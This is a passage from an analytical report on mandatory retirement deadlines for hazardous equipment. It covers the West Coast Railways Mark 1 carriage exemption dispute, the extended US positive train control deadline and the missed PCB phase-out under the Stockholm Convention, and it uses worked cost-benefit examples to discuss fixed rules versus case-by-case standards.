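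She thought West Coast could raise the money from passengers. The Jacobite carried about 101,000 a year at an average return fare of £46.58, so an extra £10 each would bring in about £1 million. That assumes the higher fare would put nobody off, but the court heard that West Coast had a monopoly and that its customers were not very sensitive to price.

The fifth ground, that the decision was irrational, failed for much the same reasons. ORR had evidence for its concerns, including the incidents at York and Reading, and a reasonable regulator could have made the same decision.

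### What the cost comparison leaves out

ORR took the view that the ban was not limited to what was reasonably practicable, and told West Coast that the cost of central locking was "not sufficient reason" to do without it. Cost could affect how long an operator had to finish the work, so ORR asked for a cost breakdown as part of a fitting programme. Like HSE, it would not consider whether a particular company could afford the work.

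ORR had nevertheless published a cost assessment in July 2021, using information from three heritage operators. The highest cost was £26,250 a carriage. ORR estimated about £348,000 for a 12-carriage train and £1.39 million for four trains, which it believed was the most any one operator ran in a day. (Twelve carriages at £26,250 come to £315,000, so the estimate for a train seems to include something extra.) ORR noted that £1.39 million was well below £2.017 million, the official value of preventing a fatality on 2019 figures.

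West Coast first estimated that fitting locks would cost at least £3 million, based on about £30,000 for each of more than 130 vehicles. Its later estimate of £7 million included lost revenue. Thornton treated it as unproven because the company gave no supporting evidence and could fit locks to the Jacobite's carriages in winter, when the service does not run.

The two sides counted different numbers of carriages. ORR's figure of £1.39 million covered 48, enough to run one day's trains, whereas West Coast counted its whole fleet. Even at ORR's price of £26,250 per carriage, locks for 130 carriages would cost £3.4 million, well above the value placed on preventing one death.

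The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the locks would prevent. Spending £1.39 million to prevent one death would be good value by the official benchmark, but spending it to prevent a hundredth of a death would not. Assuming that the locks last 20 years, and leaving out injuries, maintenance and discounting:

- deaths the locks must prevent to match their cost: £1.39 million ÷ £2.017 million = 0.69
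- equivalent rate: one death every 29 years

The old Mark 1 fleet's record gives a rough estimate of the danger. The fleet had about 2,300 vehicles, and usually two to four people a year died in falls from its doors. At that rate, 48 carriages would have 0.8 to 1.7 deaths in 20 years, enough to justify the locks. But heritage trains have bolts and stewards, and they probably make fewer journeys. If these differences already prevented nine deaths in ten, central locking could save at most 0.08 to 0.17 lives, and would cost about four to eight times its benefit. At that ratio, the locks might or might not be required under the ordinary case-by-case test.

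The figure of nine in ten is invented, and neither side produced a real one. When West Coast complained, ORR agreed that its assessment had not tried to estimate the risk of a death on the company's trains. ORR said that estimating this risk was the applicant's job, which is reasonable because the operator has the records. Thornton still counted the comparison in ORR's favour when she weighed the property claim, but the comparison is weak without an estimate of deaths prevented. Her other reasons, especially the flexible timetable and the lack of safety evidence from West Coast, are much stronger.

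### After the judgment

West Coast kept running in 2023 under temporary exemptions. One of them, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR)'s *Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (2023), was expressly meant to let it operate until the court ruled. ORR revoked the last exemption on 10 January 2024, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), and the company could no longer carry passengers on the main line in carriages that relied on bolts.

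West Coast kept selling tickets for the 2024 season, then suspended the Jacobite a week before it was due to start, according to Trains' *Scotland's 'Harry Potter' train suspends operations* (2024). In a statement published by RailAdvent, a railway news site, ORR said it was disappointed that West Coast had no contingency plan and had sold tickets without knowing whether it would get another exemption. The service restarted that April using newer coaches with central locking. In September the company agreed to buy 60 such coaches, according to an *Independent* article copied into *West Coast Railways and 'Hogwarts Express' trains* (2026), a discussion on a passenger forum.

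West Coast still wanted its Mark 1 carriages back. In February, Fender (2026) reported in *Britain's famous 'Harry Potter' train threatened again* that the company would not run the Jacobite without a new exemption. In April, RailAdvent reported that West Coast had agreed with ORR to fit central locking to all the Mark 1s it used on the main line. ORR disputed part of this, telling the BBC that the two sides had not agreed an exemption and still had to establish whether the plan was feasible and how long it would take (McKenzie, *Tourism worries after delay to new Harry Potter train season*). In its own update, *The Jacobite* (2026), West Coast Railways promised to install the locks but said it was still settling the timetable with ORR.

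The promise was a major change for a company that had gone to court to avoid fitting central locking. The work would cover 120 vehicles and probably cost more than £5 million, according to *Hogwarts Express train risks being derailed AGAIN over health and safety rules* (Dartford, 2026). That is about £42,000 per vehicle, well above both sides' earlier estimates. James Shuttleworth of West Coast said other companies had been given two years to fit a dozen coaches. He wanted "a reasonable period of time" to fit 120, though he did not expect 20 years.

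The Jacobite returned on 1 June 2026 with the newer Mark 2 coaches, according to European Rail Timetable's *Newslines June 8, 2026* (2026). Shuttleworth had said the company lost money with these coaches, partly because they need a diesel locomotive at the back to supply electricity. But the business has survived the refusal, and West Coast Railways' website, *UK's Leading Special Trains Operator*, now advertises a 2027 season.

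### When an exemption weakens the ban

An exemption does little harm to a ban if the operator achieves the same safety in another way. ORR requires this for doors but not for crash strength, so an exempted Mark 1 can still be weaker in a crash than a modern coach. The exemption therefore accepts some extra risk on a limited number of trains, and its conditions have to keep that risk small.

A long exemption without a plan for the required work can also make the ban harder to restore. In court, West Coast argued that ORR had previously exempted its system because it was safe, so ORR could not now call it unsafe. Each renewal makes that argument more persuasive. SRPS Railtours' certificate avoided this problem because it lasted less than 11 months and required the company to fit the locks in that time.

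Exemptions can penalise operators that comply early. Locomotive Services, a competitor of West Coast, began fitting central locking in 2017 and took six years, on a timetable agreed with ORR. Its managing director told the court that its fares included the cost of this work, while West Coast could run more cheaply without the locks. If ORR had renewed West Coast's exemption on the old terms, other operators would have had good reason to delay their own spending.

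Conditions also need checking, as they did for old tankers whose owners wanted to trade past the ordinary retirement date. In June 2023, after a whistle-blower's tip, ORR's inspectors travelled unannounced on the Jacobite and found that West Coast was breaking the conditions of its exemption. ORR issued a prohibition notice, then let the train resume the next day after the company proposed changes. A second unannounced inspection in July led to another suspension, and ORR withdrew the exemption. It was satisfied with the company's changes only after another inspection in August. Thornton did not rely on these events because they came after the decision she was reviewing, but they support ORR's concern that written procedures for stewards might not be followed.

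The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) publishes the certificates, so anyone can see which operators are exempt and until when. In April 2026 its *Mark 1 and hinged door rolling stock exemptions* listed nine holders. Seven had exemptions until 31 March 2028, London Underground until January 2029 and SRPS Railtours until January 2030. All nine had exemptions for crash strength, but only the North Yorkshire Moors Railway also had one for doors.

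Competitors can use this information to check on each other. In 2024, when Network Rail consulted the industry about the Jacobite's access to the track, Locomotive Services asked whether all the doors passengers could use had central locking. According to a decision letter from the Office of Rail and Road (2024), Network Rail treated this as an immediate safety concern and asked for a change to the train's carriages.

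## Why deadlines are postponed or missed

ORR could refuse to renew West Coast's exemption because few people relied on the company's trains to get to work. A regulator is in a weaker position when most owners have missed the date and enforcing it would stop a service the public needs. Congress was in that position in 2015, when most American railroads were years from finishing a safety system the law required by December. It gave them up to five more years. Governments also agreed to remove old electrical equipment containing toxic PCBs from use by 2025, and many missed that date even though it had not been postponed.

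### Why owners may not believe a date

Take the warehouse owner whose lift must have an interlock by 1 January 2030. Suppose the interlock costs £80,000, and each year she puts off buying it saves her £4,000 in interest. If the government postpones the ban by five years, waiting will save her £20,000. If the government enforces the ban, her lift will stand idle until an installer is free, which will cost her £200,000. Her best choice depends on how likely she thinks enforcement is:

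- 5 per cent chance: expected saving 0.95 × £20,000 = £19,000; expected loss 0.05 × £200,000 = £10,000
- 20 per cent chance: expected saving 0.8 × £20,000 = £16,000; expected loss 0.2 × £200,000 = £40,000

She does better to wait if the chance of enforcement is 5 per cent, but to buy the interlock if it is 20 per cent. That chance depends partly on other owners. If hers is the only lift without an interlock, an inspector can close it and few people will notice. If half the warehouses in the country are unready, closing them all would leave shops without stock, and the government will probably give way. Each owner who waits therefore makes enforcement against the others less likely.

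Postponements are common, and past ones also affect what owners expect. Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, reported in July that the US Environmental Protection Agency was giving companies more time to install air monitors and safety devices. The European Union has also postponed some of its rules on AI.

### American railroads in 2015

In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required positive train control (PTC) by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or cargoes poisonous to inhale. PTC slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. It uses radio to link computers on the locomotive, equipment beside the track and a central office.

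The fullest account of what went wrong is *Positive Train Control* (September 2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed, 20 expected to finish between one and five years late, three could not give a date, one had an exemption, and five expected to have their own tracks ready in time. Even those five might not be able to use the system fully, because they shared tracks with railroads that were further behind.

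The delay was not for want of effort. The large freight railroads expected to spend more than $9 billion. By the end of 2014, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011, and had 9,936 left. At that pace:

- locomotives equipped a year: (13,110 − 2,623) ÷ 3 = about 3,500
- time needed for the rest: 9,936 ÷ 3,500 = about 2.8 years

Equipping the locomotives alone would have taken until late 2017. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) had already reported that most railroads would miss the deadline.

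### What held up the installation

Much of the technology did not exist when Congress chose the date. A railroad needed more than 20 major components, and nobody had designed or tested them to work together on this scale. The largest railroads had expected a central server in 2014, but it was still in final testing in September 2015. Only two companies were developing these servers. One small railroad told GAO that suppliers would not return its calls until a large railroad intervened.

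Railroads also had to put up radio poles beside the track. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, learned that freight railroads had installed about 10,000 poles without the required review of their effects on the environment and on historic and tribal sites. It asked the railroads to stop while it devised a quicker review, and they told GAO that this delayed them by at least a year. In April 2015, according to their trade association, more than half of commuter railroads still had not obtained the radio frequencies they needed.

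Some railroads could not finish until others did. American railroads often run on one another's tracks, and a locomotive equipped with PTC cannot use it until the owner of the track has installed the system too. Sixteen of the 29 said their schedules depended, or might depend, on a large freight railroad or Amtrak, the national passenger operator. One large freight railroad had 260 others running on its lines and had to decide which of them needed the equipment. Similarly, British operators could not replace the last Mark 1 trains until Railtrack strengthened the power supply, and some of those trains were still running in 2005.

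The regulator was another possible bottleneck. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had to approve each railroad's safety plan, which could run to more than 5,000 pages, and had 13 staff to give technical support. The FRA took about seven months to review the first plan. In August 2015, *Most railroads won't meet safety deadline* (Lowy, 2015) reported that only three railroads had submitted plans. The FRA had no backlog then, but it could easily have had one if all the others had submitted theirs just before the deadline.

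Money was mainly a problem for the smaller railroads. One expected to spend $32 million, as much as it spent on capital projects in ten years. Five of the 13 commuter railroads said they were short of funds and considered work such as bridge repairs more urgent. Three of the four commuter railroads that expected to finish on time had received state or federal money.

### The threat to stop the trains

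Metro Magazine reported that, as the date approached, freight and passenger railroads warned Congress that they would probably have to shut down traffic on major routes unless it acted that autumn. The railroads had an interest in getting more time, but they also had legal reasons for the warning. The FRA's acting head had told Congress that fines would start on 1 January 2016 and could be $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. Federal law treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, so a railroad with 100 unfinished sections could in theory have owed $2.5 million a day, or about $900 million a year. Some railroads also feared greater liability if they had an accident.

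Several railroads told GAO that their plans would stay the same whether or not Congress moved the deadline. If that was true, enforcing the original deadline would have stopped trains without getting the equipment installed any sooner. The railroads had an obvious reason to make this claim, but the unfinished server and the number of locomotives still to equip support it.

In May 2015, eight people died when an Amtrak train took a curve too fast in Philadelphia, on track where positive train control (PTC) was not yet working. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and had recommended PTC since 1969, said the system would have prevented the crash. An attempt in Congress to extend the deadline then stalled. The later extension did not cause the crash, which happened before the original deadline, but the crash showed the danger of running trains on lines without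 PTC.

### How Congress designed the extension

The 29 railroads disagreed about what kind of extension they wanted. Fourteen preferred one new date for everyone, because railroads that share tracks need to work to the same timetable. Nine wanted the FRA to judge each case, and some feared that a general extension would let others delay. Three wanted a general extension followed by individual ones. *Positive-train-control (PTC) requirements still undecided as end-of-year deadline looms*, in Urgent Communications, describes a proposal that would have moved the date to the end of 2020.

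In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress passed the Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act, which moved the date to the end of 2018 and let the Federal Railroad Administration give a railroad up to two more years. To qualify, a railroad had to have installed all the hardware and acquired the spectrum it needed. It generally also had to have begun running trains under the system on part of its network.

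Each railroad had to file a new plan stating how much equipment it would install and how many employees it would train each year. It had to report its progress annually, and the government had to publish the reports. The FRA could fine a railroad for missing the milestones in its own plan. The FRA had received annual reports before this, but GAO found that they often lacked the detail needed to monitor individual railroads.

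Most railroads used some of the extra two years. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that all 41 railroads covered by the law had made their systems work with one another's.

In 2015 the FRA expected the requirement to cover more than 68,000 miles, but the total later shrank. A railroad could apply to exclude some lines if it stopped carrying poisonous cargo on them, and several did, which probably explains part of the difference.

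The extension's design explains only part of the result. In 2015 most of the railroads expected to finish between one and five years late, and the last of them finished five years late. There is no sign that the milestones made the work faster than the railroads had predicted. But new technology often takes longer than forecast, and this time the railroads met the final date, including those that in 2015 could not say when they would finish.

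### The world's PCB deadline

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used in transformers and capacitors, partly to prevent explosions. They can cause cancer, and they break down very slowly and build up in animals and people. A sealed transformer may expose hardly anyone to PCBs, but they can escape if it leaks, burns or is scrapped.

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants in force since 2004, bans new production of PCBs and sets a 2025 deadline for taking equipment containing them out of use. Governments have until 2028 to deal safely with the waste. The treaty's wording, set out in *Action Plan Options and Considerations for Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) and Polychlorinated Naphthalenes* (Weber, 2025), is much looser than Britain's ban on Mark 1 trains. Governments must make "determined efforts" to find, label and remove equipment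 that holds more than five litres and contains more than 0.05 per cent PCBs, starting with anything above 10 per cent. For smaller or less concentrated sources, they need only "endeavour" to do so. Both dates are "subject to review" by the treaty's members. A country that tried hard and still has PCB transformers in use could therefore argue that it has met its obligations.

Nobody knows exactly how much material containing PCBs is left, but Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Persistent Problem* that there are more than 10 million tonnes. They also found that at most 30 per cent of countries were on track to meet the 2028 deadline. Factories made only about 1 million to 1.5 million tonnes of PCBs in total, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination*. The remaining material weighs far more because it includes contaminated oil and metal.

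The best evidence that many countries missed the 2025 deadline comes from before it passed. IPEN (2023), a network of campaign groups, reported that most of the treaty's members were far from on track, and several governments acknowledged the problem in 2025. Members are due to receive a newer global report at their next conference, but the treaty's secretariat was still preparing it in December 2025, according to Harte (2025), in *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs*.

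### Why countries fell behind on PCBs

A utility cannot remove transformers it has not identified. Two weeks before the end of 2025, Weber noted that many low- and middle-income countries had still not listed all their PCB equipment. He recommended a national database of transformers, with the maker, serial number and test result for each. Countries without a list also find it harder to get funding. A new programme funded by the Global Environment Facility, the treaty's main fund, requires an up-to-date inventory and a plan for eliminating PCBs. Harte lists only six countries in its first round.

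The work is expensive. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* used an earlier estimate of 14 million tonnes and a cost of $1,000 to $5,000 a tonne for packing, transport and destruction:

- lowest cost: 14 million × $1,000 = $14 billion
- highest cost: 14 million × $5,000 = $70 billion

The Global Environment Facility had less than $1 billion for all persistent pollutants in the funding round that the paper considered. Owners can recover some of the cost because new transformers waste less electricity. Weber puts the savings at up to ten times the investment over a transformer's life. If that were typical, replacement would easily pay for itself, but a utility would still have to raise the money up front and dispose of the old oil.

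Most of the remaining PCBs are in countries that lack the means to manage them safely, according to Melymuk and colleagues. Those countries may have to send the waste abroad for destruction. Without safe disposal, taking a transformer out of use can spread the contamination. Some people have recycled PCB oil into skin cream or used it in welding, and dealers buy old equipment for its metal. Weber cites a study of eggs collected around metal plants in six countries. All 21 pooled samples exceeded the European Union's limit for dioxins and similar chemicals, and PCBs from industrial products were the main cause at most of the plants. A government that enforced the 2025 date before arranging safe disposal could have increased people's exposure.

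### What the treaty's members decided

The members met in Geneva in April and May 2025. Many reported progress on PCBs, but others expressed serious concern about meeting the dates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). In their decision, the members urged governments to meet their obligations, welcomed a strategy for doing so and asked for another report. They did not move either date or add a penalty. They took no further decision in 2026 because the next conference is due in 2027.

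The treaty's members could have extended the date. At the same conference, they gave South Korea four more years to use certain firefighting foams. They could do less about countries that simply missed the deadline, because the treaty had no procedure for non-compliance until 2023, 19 years after it came into force.

Missing a deadline may be worse than formally postponing it. Congress gave late railroads a new date and conditions for reaching it, but a utility that still runs PCB transformers has only the 2028 deadline for waste, which most countries were also expected to miss.

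### Different causes need different remedies

| Cause of delay | Positive train control | PCB equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement not ready | Yes, key software was unfinished in 2015 | No, PCB-free equipment was available, but many countries lacked safe disposal |
| Owners waiting for one another | Yes, because railroads share tracks | Not a main cause; many were waiting for money |
| Weak penalties | Fines existed, but enforcing the law could have stopped trains | No penalty in the treaty for missing the date |
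| No count of the stock | Railroads knew what they had to equip, but the FRA had poor progress data | Yes, in many low- and middle-income countries |

Larger fines would not have finished the railroads' software, and more research would not find a country's unlisted transformers.

The best argument for postponement is that the original date was wrong. Ed Hamberger, head of the freight railroads' association, said the 2015 deadline "was not realistic", according to Progressive Railroading. He spoke for the companies that had missed it, but the testing record supports his claim. Some railroads had installed hardware before the software was ready to save time, and one found thousands of defects when it tested its system. Laboratory tests found two faults in the onboard software that were serious enough to suspend trials on in-service trains. Insisting on the date could have put a faulty safety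 system into use.

Postponement also penalises owners who worked to meet the original deadline. One commuter railroad told GAO that it had spent its entire capital budget on PTC and could keep running safely only because the state paid for other urgent work. Railroads that finished later had longer to spread the cost and could learn from earlier railroads' mistakes. Unconditional extensions give owners less reason to finish early next time.

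Interim milestones reduce this problem because a regulator can enforce them while the service is still running. Under the 2015 Act, the FRA could fine a railroad for failing to install enough radios in a given year, without stopping any trains. Britain's gas companies provide better evidence that yearly requirements work, because they have stayed roughly on schedule in replacing their small iron pipes.

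Published progress figures can also help. If the warehouse owner can see that 90 per cent of lifts already have interlocks, she has less reason to expect a postponement. If the figure is 10 per cent three years before the date, the government still has time to find out why. The PTC and PCB cases do not show how much publication alone speeds up the work. Congress introduced publication for PTC together with the milestones, and the official totals under the PCB treaty only run to 2020.

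A fine that rises with time is also easier to enforce than a ban, because the government can collect it without shutting down the equipment. Suppose the warehouse owner pays £100 for the first month after the date, £200 for the second and so on. One month's delay costs her £100, but a full year costs £7,800, nearly twice the £4,000 she saves in interest. Neither case tested such a fine, and it would do little good where the owner cannot get a replacement.

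The regulator also needs a timetable for its own work. The FRA took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans, and the dispute over radio poles arose because nobody had settled the review process before the railroads started building. The FRA also asked Congress for power to require other safety technology on particular lines until PTC was ready, which would have given passengers some extra protection.

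## When a fixed date is better than a case-by-case test

A fixed date is most useful when old equipment is dangerous because of its design, a safer replacement is available, and owners have reasons to put off buying it. A case-by-case test works better when the danger varies widely between units or nobody yet knows what the replacement will cost. Many hazards fall between these cases, so a regulator has to decide how much to settle in advance and what deadline to set.

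### Deciding before or after owners act

Legal scholars call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a regulator or court settles it afterwards. A ban from 1 January 2030 on lifts without interlocks is a rule. The duty to do what is reasonably practicable is a standard, because a warehouse owner cannot be certain whether her lift needed an interlock until an inspector or court considers it.

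*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules, such as a fixed retirement date, with those of standards, such as a case-by-case safety test. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use, because each owner has to work out what the duty means for her, and an inspector or judge may have to work it out again. A rule therefore becomes better value as the number of similar cases grows. Suppose the full study of lift safety needed to set a date costs £2 million, and assessing a single lift costs £5,000. The two approaches cost the same for 400 lifts. For 1,000 lifts, individual assessment costs £5 million, and much of that cost recurs at every review.

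Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can find out what it requires with little effort or expense. HSE saw something similar in the 1990s, when small firms increasingly asked for a return to prescriptive rules and large firms resisted. Some of the small firms had little access to expertise, whereas the large ones were comfortable making their own judgements.

Lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance, as Congress did when it set tank-car dates by cargo and type of car. Critics often complain that rules are crude because they catch some safe equipment and miss some that is dangerous, but Kaplow treats this as a separate question from when the decision is made. An inspector applying a flexible standard case by case can also do so crudely.

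Kaplow's analysis assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, examined what changes when only the owners know. They use banks as their example, but the model also works for lifts. Suppose an interlock brings £100,000 of safety benefit, none of it to the owner. Fitting one costs some owners £60,000 and others £160,000, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. If 60 per cent of owners have low costs, the average cost equals the benefit:

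- 0.6 × £60,000 + 0.4 × £160,000 = £100,000

A rule that requires interlocks everywhere is therefore worthwhile only if more than 60 per cent of owners have low costs, and the regulator has to guess that share. Under a standard, the regulator can first see how many owners fit interlocks before being told to, and then decide what to demand of the rest. This works well when there are many small owners, because no single owner can change the regulator's conclusion.

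A single large owner can exploit the delay. If it overhauls its lifts without interlocks, adding them later might cost £200,000 per lift, and a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will hesitate to require them. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a strict standard loses credibility when late changes are expensive, and that the regulator would do better to announce a rule before the owner acts. Britain's gross disproportion test makes the tactic harder but does not rule it out.

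Under the same model, standards are better when compliance costs are very uncertain and late changes are cheap. Old equipment is often expensive to retrofit, which is a reason to set a rule, but the costs are also uncertain, which is a reason to wait. Congress gave too little weight to that uncertainty when it set a deadline for positive train control before anyone had made the components work together.

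### How strict rules for new equipment keep old equipment running

Governments often tighten the requirements for new equipment only, which spares existing owners the cost. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why this is popular. Retrofitting adds cost, and changing the rules for existing equipment can seem unfair. Existing owners also know what they stand to lose and can organise, as California's car owners did in the 1960s when they defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars. Established companies may welcome strict rules for new plants because they raise costs for new competitors.

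The drawback is that owners then keep their old equipment for longer. In the simple model that Stavins uses, upkeep rises as a machine ages. Under perfect competition, a firm keeps the machine until a year's upkeep equals what it earns in that year:

- C(T) = NR

Here C(T) is the yearly cost of upkeep at age T, and NR is the machine's yearly revenue after other running costs. If new machines become more expensive, firms buy them only when revenue per machine rises enough to cover the higher price. Old machines also earn that higher revenue, so they stay profitable for longer.

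Suppose a lift costs £100,000 and its yearly upkeep rises by £500 with each year of age. Ignoring interest, competition settles its revenue at £10,000 a year, and the owner replaces it after 20 years. If a new safety requirement raises the price to £121,000, revenue settles at £11,000 and owners replace their lifts after 22 years:

| | Before the requirement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the lift's life | 20 × £10,000 = £200,000 | 22 × £11,000 = £242,000 |
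| Upkeep over its life | 20 × £5,000 = £100,000 | 22 × £5,500 = £121,000 |
| Left to pay for the lift | £100,000 | £121,000 |

Those two extra years can cancel the benefit of the requirement for a long time. Suppose 10,000 lifts that have just turned 20 cause ten accidents a year in total, while the same number of ordinary new lifts would cause four and lifts built to the new requirement would cause three. Without the requirement, owners replace the lifts at once and there are four accidents a year. With it, owners wait two years, so there are ten accidents a year for two years and three a year after that. After ten years, the total is 40 accidents without the requirement and 44 with it. The totals become equal, at 56, only after 14 years.

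According to Stavins, Howard Gruenspecht's 1982 work on car emissions found that stricter standards for new equipment can increase total pollution for a time. The increase can last very long when the equipment is as durable as power plants and buildings. Stavins concludes that studies confirm that such standards delay replacement and raise costs, but that only some studies find more pollution. Nearly all this evidence concerns pollution, so the size of the effect on accidents is uncertain.

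Regulators can also discourage maintenance if they apply the new standard to old equipment only when its owner does major work on it. New Source Review, an American programme, works this way for power plants. Stavins writes in Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* that it led to long legal disputes over what counted as maintenance, and that companies deferred work, which made electricity supplies less reliable.

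A retirement deadline avoids that problem, because the date applies whether or not the owner has repaired anything. It also limits how long owners can keep old equipment, although they still have a reason to keep it until then. A government that tightens the rules for new equipment should therefore decide at the same time what will happen to existing equipment, as the IMO did for tankers in 1992.

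### Testing the conditions against the cases

Six conditions might favour a fixed date. The table compares them with the six cases, and "thin" marks a judgement based on little direct evidence.

| Condition | Mark 1 trains | Tankers | Gas mains | Tank cars | Train control | PCBs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lies in the design and is similar in every unit | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly (thin) | Partly |
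| Safer replacement exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in time | Yes, but safe disposal often lacking |
| Owner pays but does not gain | Yes | Yes (thin) | Partly | Yes (thin) | Yes (thin) | Partly |
| Each owner waits for the rest | Yes (thin) | Yes (thin) | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Individual assessments are costly or easily gamed | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes (thin) |
| An accident had made the risk publicly intolerable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (thin) |
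| **What happened to the date** | Missed by about 11 months | Brought forward twice, with extensions | On schedule so far | Last date is 2029 | Met after five extra years | Missed by many countries |

The results most closely match whether a replacement was available. Owners who could buy one and dispose of the old equipment safely finished on time or soon after. But governments set a date in all six cases, so the table cannot show how often a case-by-case test would have worked as well. The closest to a fair comparison is within the gas programme, where companies removed a far larger share of the small pipes, which had a deadline, than of the medium-sized pipes, which did not.

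A single date is fair when the hazard is in the design, because good maintenance cannot remove it. HSE already treats some precautions this way, expecting a machine to have its guard in place however briefly anyone uses it. Where the danger depends on location, a date can still work if the most dangerous units are retired first, as the gas mains show, or if the date covers only some of the stock. When HSE proposed automatic braking at signals in 1998, Railtrack's safety director, Rod Muttram, told Railway Gazette that equipping a quarter of the signals would bring over 96 per cent of the benefit.

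A fixed date adds something to the general duty if the duty is hard to enforce, or if an owner who complies first will lose business to those who wait, as Britain's train operators could when they bid for franchises. Owners have little reason to pay for safety that benefits only other people, but this alone does not justify a date, because the general duty already makes them pay for precautions that bring them no profit. ORR used similar reasoning in 2014 to keep the rule that passengers must be able to contact staff in an emergency, so that passengers would not lose this protection because of cost.

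The theoretical case that owners will game individual assessments is stronger than the evidence that they do. British Rail's estimate of its coaches' remaining life and the gas companies' risk thresholds both favoured whoever would have paid for the work, but nothing in the record proves that the bias was deliberate in either case. Even without gaming, ordinary error and convenient assumptions are enough to make individual assessments unreliable, as when inspectors failed to find the *Erika*'s defects.

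In five of the six cases, serious accidents happened before the government set the date, whether or not owners later met it. Such accidents help explain why governments act, but they are a poor guide to whether a date will work.

### Choosing the date

The regulator can start from the year in which owners would have replaced the equipment anyway and consider moving the date forward one year at a time. It should stop when one more year's advance would cost more than the extra harm it avoids. The most that an advance is worth paying for is:

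- old units still in use × (yearly risk from an old unit − yearly risk from its replacement) × value of the harm × disproportion factor

The risks are expected deaths per unit per year, and the value of the harm is the value of preventing a fatality. The disproportion factor is how many times larger than the benefit the cost can be before the regulator considers it grossly disproportionate. A factor of 1 gives costs and benefits equal weight.

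Moving a deadline forward by a year costs roughly what owners pay to have the new equipment a year sooner, minus the upkeep they save on the old. Each further year usually costs more, because the equipment being replaced is younger and needs less upkeep, and installers have to work faster. HSE's guidance on costs is to deduct savings that owners will actually make, but not gains from a better reputation.

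Here is an example with invented numbers. The owners of 1,000 old lifts would all replace them in year 10. Each old lift causes 0.001 deaths a year on average, and a new lift causes 0.0002. The value of preventing a fatality is £2 million.

- extra deaths from keeping the old lifts: 1,000 × (0.001 − 0.0002) = 0.8 a year
- value of avoiding them: 0.8 × £2 million = £1.6 million
- the same with a disproportion factor of 3: £4.8 million

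| Advance | Cost | Worthwhile at factor 1? | Worthwhile at factor 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 to year 9 | £1.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| Year 9 to year 8 | £1.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| Year 8 to year 7 | £2.0 million | No | Yes |
| Year 7 to year 6 | £2.9 million | No | Yes |
| Year 6 to year 5 | £4.2 million | No | Yes |
| Year 5 to year 4 | £6.5 million | No | No |
| Year 4 to year 3 | £11.0 million | No | No |

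The regulator should choose year 8 if it weighs costs and benefits equally, and year 5 if it accepts costs up to three times the benefit. The year 5 date would become year 7 if the extra risk were half as large, and year 4 if it were twice as large. Discounting makes little difference, because the cost and benefit of each move to an earlier date fall in roughly the same year.

If the new lifts were only as safe as the old ones, the difference in risk would be zero. Multiplying zero by any disproportion factor still gives zero, so bringing the date forward would not be worth paying for. If the new lifts were more dangerous, an earlier date would lead to more deaths. The "replacement" here has to mean whatever owners will really use. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads people to use a more hazardous one. A ban on old lifts would likewise do harm if many warehouses then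 sent their staff up ladders with heavy boxes.

A later deadline is justified if cheap precautions can reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose owners can fit a simple gate that cuts the risk from each old lift to 0.0004 deaths a year. The extra risk from keeping the old lifts then falls to 0.2 deaths a year, or £1.2 million at factor 3. Only the first advance of the deadline is now worthwhile, so the best date moves from year 5 to year 9.

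Checking one year at a time works only if each year cut from the deadline costs more than the last. If cutting the first year requires a new factory and cutting the next few costs almost nothing, the regulator should instead compare the total costs and benefits of each possible date.

HSE's gas programme would fail this test, because justifying 30 years over 35 would require a disproportion factor of about 650, far above any normal one. HSE also wanted other benefits, such as reassuring the public. A regulator that wants to pay for such benefits should state them separately, so that ministers and the public can judge whether they are worth the money.

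### Three objections to a fixed date

Retirement deadlines can use money that would save more lives elsewhere. HSE does not consider whether a railway's safety budget would do more good in the National Health Service, because it regards that as a question for the government. That is a reasonable limit for a safety regulator, but it means ministers have to make the comparison before they approve a date. The money would not necessarily go to hospitals, since a private owner who saves £80,000 on an interlock can keep it. The objection is stronger when the money would otherwise pay for safety work in the same industry. American commuter railroads, for example, considered bridge repairs more urgent than train control.

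Higher costs can also lead people to switch to something more dangerous. HSE does not expect a railway operator to work out whether higher fares will make passengers travel by road instead, but it accepts that the government may consider this. In the date calculation, any extra road deaths count as part of the risk from the replacement.

Early scrapping wastes equipment that still works, but the calculation already counts the useful years that the owner loses. It leaves out the purchase price because the owner has spent that money whatever the regulator decides. Fairness is harder to settle, because someone who bought a lift last year loses far more than someone whose lift is nearly worn out. An age limit or a long notice period reduces the difference. Stavins points out that leaving old equipment alone is also unfair, because new firms then have to meet a stricter requirement than the established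 firms they compete with.

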